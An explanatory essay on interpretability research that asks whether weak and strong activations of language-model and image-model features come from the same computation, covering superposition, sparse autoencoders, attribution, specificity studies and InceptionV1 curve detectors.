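# Whether strong and weak activations of a feature share a mechanism

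## What a feature's activation is, and what sharing a mechanism means

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between represent. They often describe these numbers in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that they treat as single units of meaning, such as "text in Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". A feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly the feature responds to a given input. Most features have an activation of zero on most inputs. When a feature does respond, its activation can be anywhere from barely above zero to its maximum.

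People usually name a feature after looking at the inputs where its activation is highest. Whether the name also fits the weak activations depends on what produces them. A weak activation might come from the same computation as a strong one but with weaker input, from noise, or from a different computation that happens to activate the same feature. Researchers disagree about which is typical, and the answer matters for any monitor that raises an alarm when a feature's activation passes a threshold.

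### Why researchers look for features instead of neurons

Neurons, the individual units of a network, can be hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active doesn't tell an observer which of the four is present.

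One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks trained to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The network kept only the most important numbers, one per dimension, when all of them were always nonzero. When each number was usually zero, the network stored more numbers than it had dimensions, along directions that were not perpendicular.

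Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbour's own concept is absent. As Elhage and colleagues put it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and replacing negative results with zero removes these false readings, but makes the true ones somewhat low. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active at strength 1, their contributions add up to 0.62, so 0.31 remains after the subtraction and looks like a weak activation of the absent feature.

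Real models have thousands of dimensions, so individual overlaps can be far smaller. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, implies that if 65,536 directions share 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.015 or more in absolute value (0 means perpendicular, 1 means identical). Actual features can lie much closer together than this minimum. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24 among three features of the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

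Units can become polysemantic for reasons other than lack of room. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron is on for only one concept and about 0.7 if it is on for two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron. A unit could also, in principle, serve one function at high activation and another at low activation, which is one of the possibilities in dispute.

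### How a sparse autoencoder computes an activation

If the features are directions and nobody knows which directions, a method has to find them. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on recordings of the model's internal activity. Write x for that activity at one token. For each feature the sparse autoencoder has a list of weights w, as long as x, and a single number b, the bias. The activation is

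f = ReLU(w·x + b)

The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when x points along w. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold for activation. If b is −2, the feature stays at zero until w·x exceeds 2.

The other half of the sparse autoencoder rebuilds x from the activations:

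x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is the direction that belongs to a feature, each f says how much of it to add, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activation and pushes most activations to zero. It includes the length ‖d‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to match, without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, to train dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted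 for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% lies outside any feature.

Someone examining individual neurons can miss a direction found this way. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied has sizeable coefficients on 27 different neurons. When they searched for neurons with Arabic text among their top 20 examples, they found one, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, reports that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret and more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

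These directions may or may not be the units the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues declined to take a position. Shi and colleagues prefer to call a sparse autoencoder's units "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model really uses. They cite experiments from 2026 that give reason for caution, in which Korznikov and colleagues held a sparse autoencoder's directions close to their random starting points and it still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders routinely, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe them as a valuable tool and present a new variant.

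The strength of an activation also depends on the design of the sparse autoencoder. The training penalty on activation favors values that are slightly too low, even when the same features are active. Shi and colleagues compare several designs that respond to this problem. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold and passes any value above it at full size. TopK keeps only the highest values on each input and sets the others to zero, so a weak activation can vanish just because other features were stronger. A transcoder, a related model, predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input, but computes its activations in the same general way.

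### One number, several histories

The activity x has a history, and in a transformer, the standard design for language models, that history takes a convenient form. Each component (an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately) adds its output to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream, and describe it as simply the sum of all earlier layers' outputs and the original embedding, the list of numbers that first represents the token. If x is a sum, then so is its product with w:

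w·x = w·x₁ + w·x₂ + w·x₃ + …

Each term is one component's contribution to the feature. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to divide an activation among the attention heads of a layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to extend the split back through the MLP layers, so that each contribution comes from an earlier feature and equals that feature's activation times a connecting weight. To make the contributions add up on a given input, the method must hold the attention patterns (which token draws on which) and the scaling factors that normalise the activity fixed at their values on that input. The split therefore shows what information reached the feature, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

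To see why the split matters, suppose a feature labeled "lighthouses" has a bias of −2. On a long description of a lighthouse, component A contributes 6, B contributes 3 and D contributes 1, for a total of 10. Adding the bias gives an activation of 8. Three other texts each produce an activation of 2.

| Text | From A | From B | From D | From C | From 37 others | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
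| Long description of a lighthouse | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Passing mention of a lighthouse | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Computer code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Recipe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.7 (0.1 each) | 4 | 2 |

The last column alone does not distinguish the passing mention, the code and the recipe. It also exaggerates the relative gap between strong and weak activations. The passing mention receives 40% as much input as the long description, but its activation is only 25% as high because the bias subtracts 2 from both. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2 in place of the bias, the activations would be 10 for the long description and 4 for the passing mention.

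### What counts as the same mechanism

A feature's upstream pathways are the earlier components whose outputs add up to its activation. A strong and a weak activation share a mechanism when they come from the same pathways in about the same proportions. The long description and the passing mention share a mechanism because A supplies 60%, B 30% and D 10% of each activation. The code's activation has a different mechanism because it comes entirely from C, which contributes nothing to the long description's activation. The recipe's activation is accumulated leakage, in which forty components each add a trace too small to exceed the bias alone. A, B and D are among the forty, but together they supply only 7.5% of the total.

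Establishing leakage requires a comparison with the strong case, because a large number of small contributions is not enough. If the long description's 10 had also come from those forty components, at 0.25 each, the recipe and the long description would share a mechanism, though a widely distributed one.

Most real cases will presumably fall in between, so sharing has to be a matter of degree. For example, a text might get 1.2 from A, 0.6 from B, 0.2 from D and 2 from C. Its activation is again 2, and half of its input arrives by the old route. One crude measure of sharing adds up the smaller of each component's percentage shares in the two cases. Compared with the long description, the passing mention scores 100%, the mixed text 50%, the recipe 7.5% and the code zero. Real contributions can also be negative, which makes percentage shares hard to interpret, so a researcher might instead use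 the cosine between the two lists of contributions. That gives the recipe 0.23 and the mixed text 0.56. The order is the same, but the figures differ enough that "mostly shared" means little without a stated measure.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide the model. Kissane and colleagues inspected every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. If A is such a head, its 6 and its 2.4 may come from different roles, in which case the proportions would match only because both roles are counted under one head. The answer also depends on how far back we trace the computation. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to its name. Pixels and words enter a model as different numbers, so the earliest steps must differ even if the last ones are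 the same.

The split shows what each component contributed on one input, but finding out what would happen without a component requires an experiment. In the table, subtracting A's 6 from the activation on the long description leaves 2. In a working model, though, B may take A's output as part of its input, so removing A would also change B's 3. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that although the stream is a sum of outputs, each output depends non-linearly on the earlier ones, so the sum does not predict the result of an intervention.

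### Meaning, cause and effect

In the example so far, the text with the shared mechanism was also the one about a lighthouse, but meaning and cause don't always go together. A Welsh sentence about a lighthouse might activate the feature through C alone, sharing the meaning but not the cause. A passage about a church tower by the sea might activate it through A, B and D in the usual proportions, which is the same cause, even though the label doesn't fit. Templeton and colleagues observed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, part of a general pattern in which weaker activations fit the label less well. That observation is about meaning and is compatible with every row of the table.

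A feature can be most active in a different part of the input from the part that caused it to activate. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an image-model feature labeled "Despair" whose highest activation in one picture falls on a patch of bare floor. Attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the activation, pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

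An activation's effect is a separate question from its cause. At an activation of 2, the feature adds the same 2d to the reconstruction whether the text was the passing mention, the code or the recipe. Activations with different causes can therefore make the same contribution to later layers. That contribution can still have different results, because the later layers are non-linear and the rest of the activity differs from text to text.

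A label based on a feature's top examples is also not enough to establish what the feature does to the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer" and added its direction to the model's activity at increasing strengths. Before they added it, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate strength, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, and at double that strength no answers contained one. Only a minority of the answers at the moderate strength were fully coherent, though a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B was cleaner. The moderate addition was also nearly a third of the typical size of the model's entire activity and was applied at every token, so the experiment is better evidence about labels than about what weak activations do when they occur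 naturally.

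## Features become less specific as they weaken

The concept in a feature's label is nearly always present when the feature is strongly active, but often missing when the feature is weakly active. The feature's specificity, meaning how often the concept is present when the feature is active, therefore falls as activation weakens. Any account of weak activations has to explain this decline, which Anthropic researchers measured in 2023 and again in 2024.

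### Arabic script and DNA

To measure specificity, researchers need a way to decide whether the concept is present without consulting the feature. Bricken and colleagues solved this for a one-layer language model by choosing concepts that a program can recognize from characters alone. For their Arabic-script feature, which responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, they gave each token s the score

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

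The score compares how common a token is in Arabic-script text with how common it is in the whole dataset. A token equally common in both gets a score of zero. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that occurs only in Arabic-script text is about 770 times as common there as in the whole dataset, which gives a score of about 6.6 with natural logarithms.

Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were Arabic script. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the activation and the score (thresholded at zero) was 0.74. The correlation is below 1 partly because the feature misses some Arabic text. For example, it stayed at zero on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature was active.

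Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature, far more than its share of the data. The data contain about 768 other tokens for every Arabic-script token, but the barely active range contains only three. By Bayes' rule, an Arabic-script token is therefore about 256 times as likely as another token to fall in that range. For activations above 5, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 38,000. Weak activations are much weaker evidence of Arabic script than strong ones, but they are still substantial evidence.

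This rules out noise unrelated to Arabic as the whole explanation, but interference is still possible. The dictionary contains several other Arabic-script features, and if their directions overlap with this one, their activity will leak into it mainly on Arabic text. The weak activations of a similar Hebrew feature may reflect the same kind of interference, since many of them fall on other languages with non-Latin scripts.

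Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and found a matching feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's. The new feature was more specific than the original at activations between 0 and 1, so the concept alone doesn't determine how much unrelated text appears in the weak range. Because both the model and the dictionary were new, we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference.

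Some of the apparent decline in specificity can also come from how it is measured. A second feature in the original model responds to DNA sequences, and all ten randomly chosen examples above an activation of 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature was often active on text that the scoring program did not count as DNA. The researchers read a sample of these cases and found that all but two were DNA. The program recognized only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT".

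### Claude 3 Sonnet

A program can't recognize a reference to a bridge by its characters. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers therefore had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The grades ran from 0 to 3:

| Grade | How the feature's label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |
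| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the context near it |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the context |
| 0 | It is irrelevant throughout |

The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and the grades for fit got worse as the activations weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. A transit infrastructure feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

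The grades depend on both whether and where the concept appears in the text. A feature that activates on a word because a bridge was mentioned several sentences earlier could get a 1 even if it was responding to the right concept.

The study also started from texts where the feature was active, so it could not show how often the feature stays weak or inactive when the text is about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found this property, called sensitivity, harder to measure. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature responded strongly to each version.

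### Five possible explanations

*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers five explanations for the decline and doesn't choose between them. They don't map neatly onto the three views of weak activations.

Strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. Ambiguous text would then produce weak activations, and the concept would often turn out to be absent. This would favor the view that a weak activation is the same computation as a strong one, run on weaker evidence. The Arabic figures are compatible with this explanation, and Bricken and colleagues also thought that activation level seemed to correspond to "intensity" or "confidence". Other researchers are more cautious. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a framework for testing hypotheses about the concepts in a body of text, ignores activation strength by default because it is not yet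 well understood. The through-holes also fit this explanation poorly, since it is hard to believe that the model was even slightly confident that a screw hole was transit infrastructure.

Strength might instead reflect how central an example is. Suppose that three components contribute to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one adding 4 for San Francisco, another 4 for suspension bridges and the third 2 for landmarks. The Golden Gate Bridge then activates the feature at 10. Alcatraz activates it at 6, through the San Francisco and landmark components, and a famous suspension bridge in another city also activates it at 6, through the suspension bridge and landmark components. This also favors the view that weak activations are the same computation with less input, but the components no longer contribute in the same proportions. On the percentage-share measure used for the lighthouse texts, Alcatraz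 and the other bridge each score 60% against the Golden Gate Bridge, but only 33% against each other. Two weak activations of a feature could therefore have less in common with each other than either has with the strong one.

The sparse autoencoder could also cause this loss of specificity. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a learned direction might be slightly misaligned with the correct one. Suppose it is tilted 15 degrees toward a neighboring concept whose direction is perpendicular to the correct one. The correct concept at strength 10 then gives a reading of 9.7 (10 × cos 15°), and the neighboring concept at strength 10 gives 2.6 (10 × sin 15°). Strong readings barely change, but the neighboring concept now produces weak ones. This favors the noise view, since the weak activation is an artifact of the dictionary. Tracing it upstream would still lead to the components that compute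 the neighboring concept, so finding separate pathways behind weak and strong activations would not by itself establish that the model uses the feature for two purposes.

Interference has a similar effect but arises in the model itself, making it harder for Sonnet to activate a feature on exactly the right examples. It also supports the noise view. A better dictionary would remove the errors caused by a tilted direction, but the model's own features would still overlap. Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they observed that rounding them to zero can improve specificity with little loss in reconstruction.

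Finally, the label might be slightly wrong. If the transit feature responds to ways of getting through or across things, then through-holes are a fair example and the feature is more specific than its grades suggest. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a related problem in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from 2024, where labels based on the strongest examples mostly described one or a few languages and missed weaker examples.

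A wrong label is compatible with all three views. Weak and strong activations may well share a mechanism if the right label is a single broader concept, but the feature may have different functions at different strengths if the right label is "the Golden Gate Bridge, or else something unrelated". The other four explanations make that last view unlikely, although Bricken and colleagues did allow that some polysemanticity "may be hiding in low activations".

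### How far the pattern extends

Both Anthropic teams chose the features in these detailed studies because they were easy to check. Bricken and colleagues call theirs cherry-picked, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that its four are not representative. A feature is more likely to be chosen if its strongest examples are clean, but its weak examples aren't selected in the same way, so some of the decline in specificity may come from the choice of features. Arabic script is also unusually clear-cut. Other concepts have fuzzier boundaries, even simple ones such as base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, because letters like "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. We also can't tell from a handful of chosen features how often each of the five explanations is right.

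Bricken and colleagues found some evidence for this in a wider sample. They divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. One of them graded examples from 412 intervals, drawn from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. For features, the higher intervals fitted the overall interpretation better than the lower ones did. This was one person's judgment, but *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Judges who had to spot an example that didn't belong were up to 20% more accurate with examples from the strongest activation decile than with examples from the weakest.

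Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated parts of the Claude 3 Sonnet study on a small scale. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, with public dictionaries of about 32,000 features per layer. For a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", they chose sentences to match each of the four grades, from one about quantum fluctuations at 0 to one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse at 3. Both the highest activation and the average nonzero activation rose with each grade. This reverses the original test by choosing texts according to how related they are and then measuring the activation.

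Other features in their study fit the idea that weak activations are less central examples. One labeled as the phrase "would have" and similar expressions was most active on "have" after "would", and less active on "would be" and "could have". But relatedness doesn't fully explain activation, since the coffee feature missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema", which are closely related to coffee. Strong activations can also fail to match a feature's label. A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was strongly active on a photographer's camera exposure. Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how common such cases are.

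*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses more data and starts with tokens where the concept is known to be present. It tests image and text models, including Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The main results use linear separators, which are directions trained on labeled examples to distinguish a concept from everything else, so they may not carry over to sparse autoencoder features. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens that didn't, but most images containing the concept had at least one token above that threshold. Including activations weaker than the top 5–10% of those on the concept's own tokens made detection worse.

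Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention heads that read a concept's direction and write back along the same direction. In a simplified version, each token's score s changes as follows:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ × (weighted average of all the scores)

The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), so tokens with high scores draw mostly on other tokens with high scores. Suppose that 97 of 100 tokens score 0 and the other three score 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, one pass turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0.06, 1.19, 2.61 and 4.49. The gaps between successive scores were all 1 and are now 1.13, 1.42 and 1.88, so they have widened most at the top.

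After enough passes, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores fade, but the researchers argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen. Ablating heads of this kind shrank the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than ablating randomly chosen heads did.

This mechanism somewhat supports the view that strong and weak activations come from the same computation, because the head applies one rule to every token. It also makes that view harder to test. In the example, the head supplies about 33% of the strongest token's new score, but only about 16% of the new score of the token that started at 1. A comparison of upstream pathways would find that the two tokens only partly share a mechanism, even though the head applied the same rule to both.

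## The view that weak activations are the same computation with less to work on

On this view, a feature carries out one computation, and it activates weakly when the input contains only part of what that computation responds to. The most thorough evidence for this comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied ten of its neurons that respond to curves, across the whole range of activations, including the weak ones. A follow-up in 2021 explained how the network's weights produce those responses.

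### The purity claim

The ten neurons are in 3b, an early layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a family in which each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a different orientation.

The researchers claimed that these neurons are pure, with no meaningful second function. They saw the neurons' weak responses to straight edges and angles as a natural extension of the curve-detecting algorithm rather than a second function, since an edge or an angle matches part of a curve.

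The team used feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They always got curves, even when they also optimized for variety. But they warned that a neuron could behave quite differently away from its extremes, for example by responding weakly to a second kind of image that has nothing to do with curves. They therefore tested neuron 3b:379 at every level of activation, limiting themselves to one neuron because some of the tests took a lot of manual work.

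### Tests on neuron 3b:379

The neuron's value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11% of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they increase. The team sampled images from the whole range, including the negative values that the ReLU normally sets to zero.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the preferred shape and orientation |
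| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines and images with no arc, plus some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

A single computation would produce this gradual change. However, someone who knows that an image activated a curve neuron may see a curve that isn't there. One of the researchers therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The images came in equal numbers from activation bands 100 units wide. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the neuron were labeled as neither curves nor imperfect curves.

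To find out why, the team attributed the neuron's activation to neurons in the previous layer, 3a, counting each one's contribution as its activation times its weight. (This ignores one ReLU in the connection between the layers.) They then generated a picture that would strongly activate the contributing neurons. For many of the puzzling images, the picture showed a subtle curve that the labeller had missed. The labeller had been struggling with afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and the team concluded that the neuron sometimes detected curves better than a person could.

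The pictures suggest that many weak activations came through the same kinds of input as the strong ones. But the main inputs to 3b:379 respond to small curves and lines, so a picture built from those inputs will tend to contain curves whatever was in the original image. The pictures are therefore less convincing as evidence that the original images contained curves, and only one person had labelled them.

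The researchers attributed the weakly activating images they couldn't otherwise explain to labelling errors or to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Sampling equally from each band makes weak activations look much rarer than they are. In ordinary data nearly all positive activations are weak, although curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total when activations are weighted by size.

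Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the team also drew their own. The best of these activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images, and changing their colour or filling made little difference. Straight edges, which the team treated as curves of infinite radius, partly activated the neuron in a narrow band of orientations. Angles activated it when either arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The strongest response rose with each step as the team gradually rounded off the corner. Such a smooth transition would be surprising if angles and curves activated the neuron through unrelated routes.

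The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. A nearly perfect curve can therefore produce a much weaker activation than one that looks almost the same, so activation strength is an unreliable guide to how good the curve is.

### The algorithm in the weights

Olah and colleagues found that the curve neurons in 3b are built mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in 3a. The connection between an early curve detector and a 3b neuron with the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights form an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A short piece of curve at any point on the arc therefore adds to the activation if it runs in the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite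 orientation have negative weights along the arc.

A simplified version shows why such an algorithm responds weakly to near misses. Suppose the detector checks nine points along an arc, where the preferred edge directions are −40°, −30° and so on up to +40°. Each point contributes 1 if the edge there has exactly the preferred direction, and 1/30 less for each degree of error, reaching zero at 30 degrees. The bias is −2. The last column below compares each shape with the matching curve, point by point, on the percentage-share measure used for the lighthouse texts.

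| Shape | Sum | Activation | Sharing with the matching curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 9 | 7 | 100% |
| Curve bent half as much | 5.7 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Angle with arms at −25° and +25° | 5.3 | 3.3 | 82% |
| Matching curve turned by 15° | 4.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Straight line at 0° | 3 | 1 | 56% |
| One arm of the angle alone | 2.7 | 0.7 | 44% |

Lines and angles activate the detector because some of their edges run in the right direction at the right point. The detector has no separate rule for them. An opposing curve, with directions from +40° to −40°, matches only near the middle. Its sum of 1.7 is too small to overcome the bias, even without negative weights.

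The same algorithm can still use its inputs in different proportions. The line gets all its activation from the five middle points, so under the definition used here it only partly shares a mechanism with the matching curve. The turned curve scores 100% because the example counts contributions by position. Counting by neuron could give a much lower score, since a turned curve in InceptionV1 activates a different mix of early detectors, which prefer different orientations. These neighbouring detectors also have positive weights, often larger on the side of the arc that they match better. A low score would then be misleading, because the network is doing the same computation with detectors for rotated orientations.

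Any neuron applies the same weights to every input, even if it responds to several unrelated things, so the purity claim is informative only if the weights serve a single purpose. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the weights by building an artificial version of the circuit from scratch. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the team wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

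The reconstruction shows that one understandable algorithm can produce both strong responses to good curves and weaker responses to poor ones, but not that every weak response in the original network comes from that algorithm. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for. Those weights hardly matter when the main inputs are strongly active, but when the main inputs contribute little, a number of small contributions could determine whether a neuron activates weakly or not at all. So they left open the possibility that the neurons also respond to other stimuli that are rare or activate them only weakly.

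### Why curves are a favourable case

Curves suit this kind of study unusually well because a researcher can draw one and then flatten or turn it by a known amount, which gives "near miss" an exact meaning. Curve-detecting neurons are also only a few layers from the image, so researchers can trace their inputs all the way back to it. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but had about 80% coverage in the early layers.

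The curve detectors in 3b are especially clean compared with those in other layers. Curve detectors in the two layers before 3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the researchers called echoes, so a weak activation in those layers can mean the opposite of the neuron's label. In 4a, the layer after 3b, one neuron looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Images from the dataset showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the extra responses made sense under this new label.

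Some neurons in layer 3b respond to curves in two very different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer and split one of these neurons mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. A stronger sparsity penalty lowered the maximum activation of the double-curve feature and raised those of the single-curve features, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton also found features for curve orientations that no known neuron covered.

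Deeper in the network, a single label can cover separate pathways. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads largely separately over three layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either one. Two dog photographs could therefore activate the same neuron equally strongly through mostly different inputs. The difference in mechanism here comes from the direction the head faces and need not be related to activation strength.

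More recent work has also changed how researchers interpret the curve neurons. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature is a small group of directions instead of a single one. One group was active for curves in all orientations, and its activity formed a closed loop as the curve turned. Fel and colleagues concluded that each curve neuron reads from part of this single continuous structure.

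A weak activation could therefore also mean that a curve is clear but away from the neuron's preferred angle. Suppose the point (r cos θ, r sin θ) represents a curve of clarity r at angle θ, and a neuron outputs the first coordinate. The output is 0.5 for a faint curve (r = 0.5) at the preferred angle, θ = 0, and also for a perfectly clear curve (r = 1) 60 degrees away. The neuron does the same computation in both cases, but in the second there is strong evidence for a curve. Fel and colleagues separate the two cases by using the length of the whole group's activity to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the group to measure which version is present.

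### Intensity, confidence or typicality

In the general form of this view, a direction represents what is present and the length along it represents how much. Chris Olah called the second part "Intensity as Scaling" in a July 2024 note for Anthropic. If a feature's direction is d, then 2d and 8d represent the same thing at different intensities. Olah extended this to features with several dimensions, such as the loop of curves. Each point on the loop defines a ray from zero, and the meaning changes only with the angle, not along the ray. Olah was not at all confident that these definitions would last.

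Scaling also makes "less to work on" precise, because every contribution shrinks by the same factor, as with the passing mention of a lighthouse. But the hypothesis is about what a given length represents, and it doesn't require weak and strong activations to arise this way. In the lighthouse example, computer code activated the feature through a different component.

Researchers often rely on the general view in practice. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) proposes a sentiment measure that projects a sentence onto a direction, assuming that sentiment gets stronger further along it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that model physical systems, fixes every direction at length 1 so that "a larger code unambiguously means a stronger presence of the direction". This is true of the direction by construction, but whether a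 larger code also means more of the concept in the label is an empirical question. "How much" of a concept is present could also mean at least three things.

Intensity is how much of a property is present, confidence is how likely it is to be present, and typicality is how good an example the input is. An input can be high on one and low on another. "She was mildly annoyed" describes low-intensity anger with high confidence, while "He may have been furious" describes more intense anger with less confidence. A penguin is certainly a bird, but not a typical one. The activation of the curve neurons seems closest to typicality, because it depends mostly on how well the shape matches and very little on colour or brightness.

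Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of intensity, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. After removing components that also varied in neutral text, they measured the model's activity along these directions on prompts that differed only in a number. In one prompt, a user reported taking X mg of Tylenol for back pain. According to the Luo Lab at Stanford, the representation of fear increased as the dose crossed into unsafe levels.

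Since almost all the words stayed the same, the change is hard to explain by vocabulary. It shows that the strength of a direction can vary with the meaning of a situation. But a larger dose makes harm both more serious and more likely, so the strength could reflect either intensity or confidence. The test also didn't trace which components produced the low and high values, so it can't show whether they share a mechanism.

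Confidence is also difficult to isolate because the Arabic-script results described earlier show only that a stronger activation gives an observer better evidence that the concept is present. That would be true of any detector with more false positives at low activations, whether or not the model uses the activation's strength as an estimate of probability.

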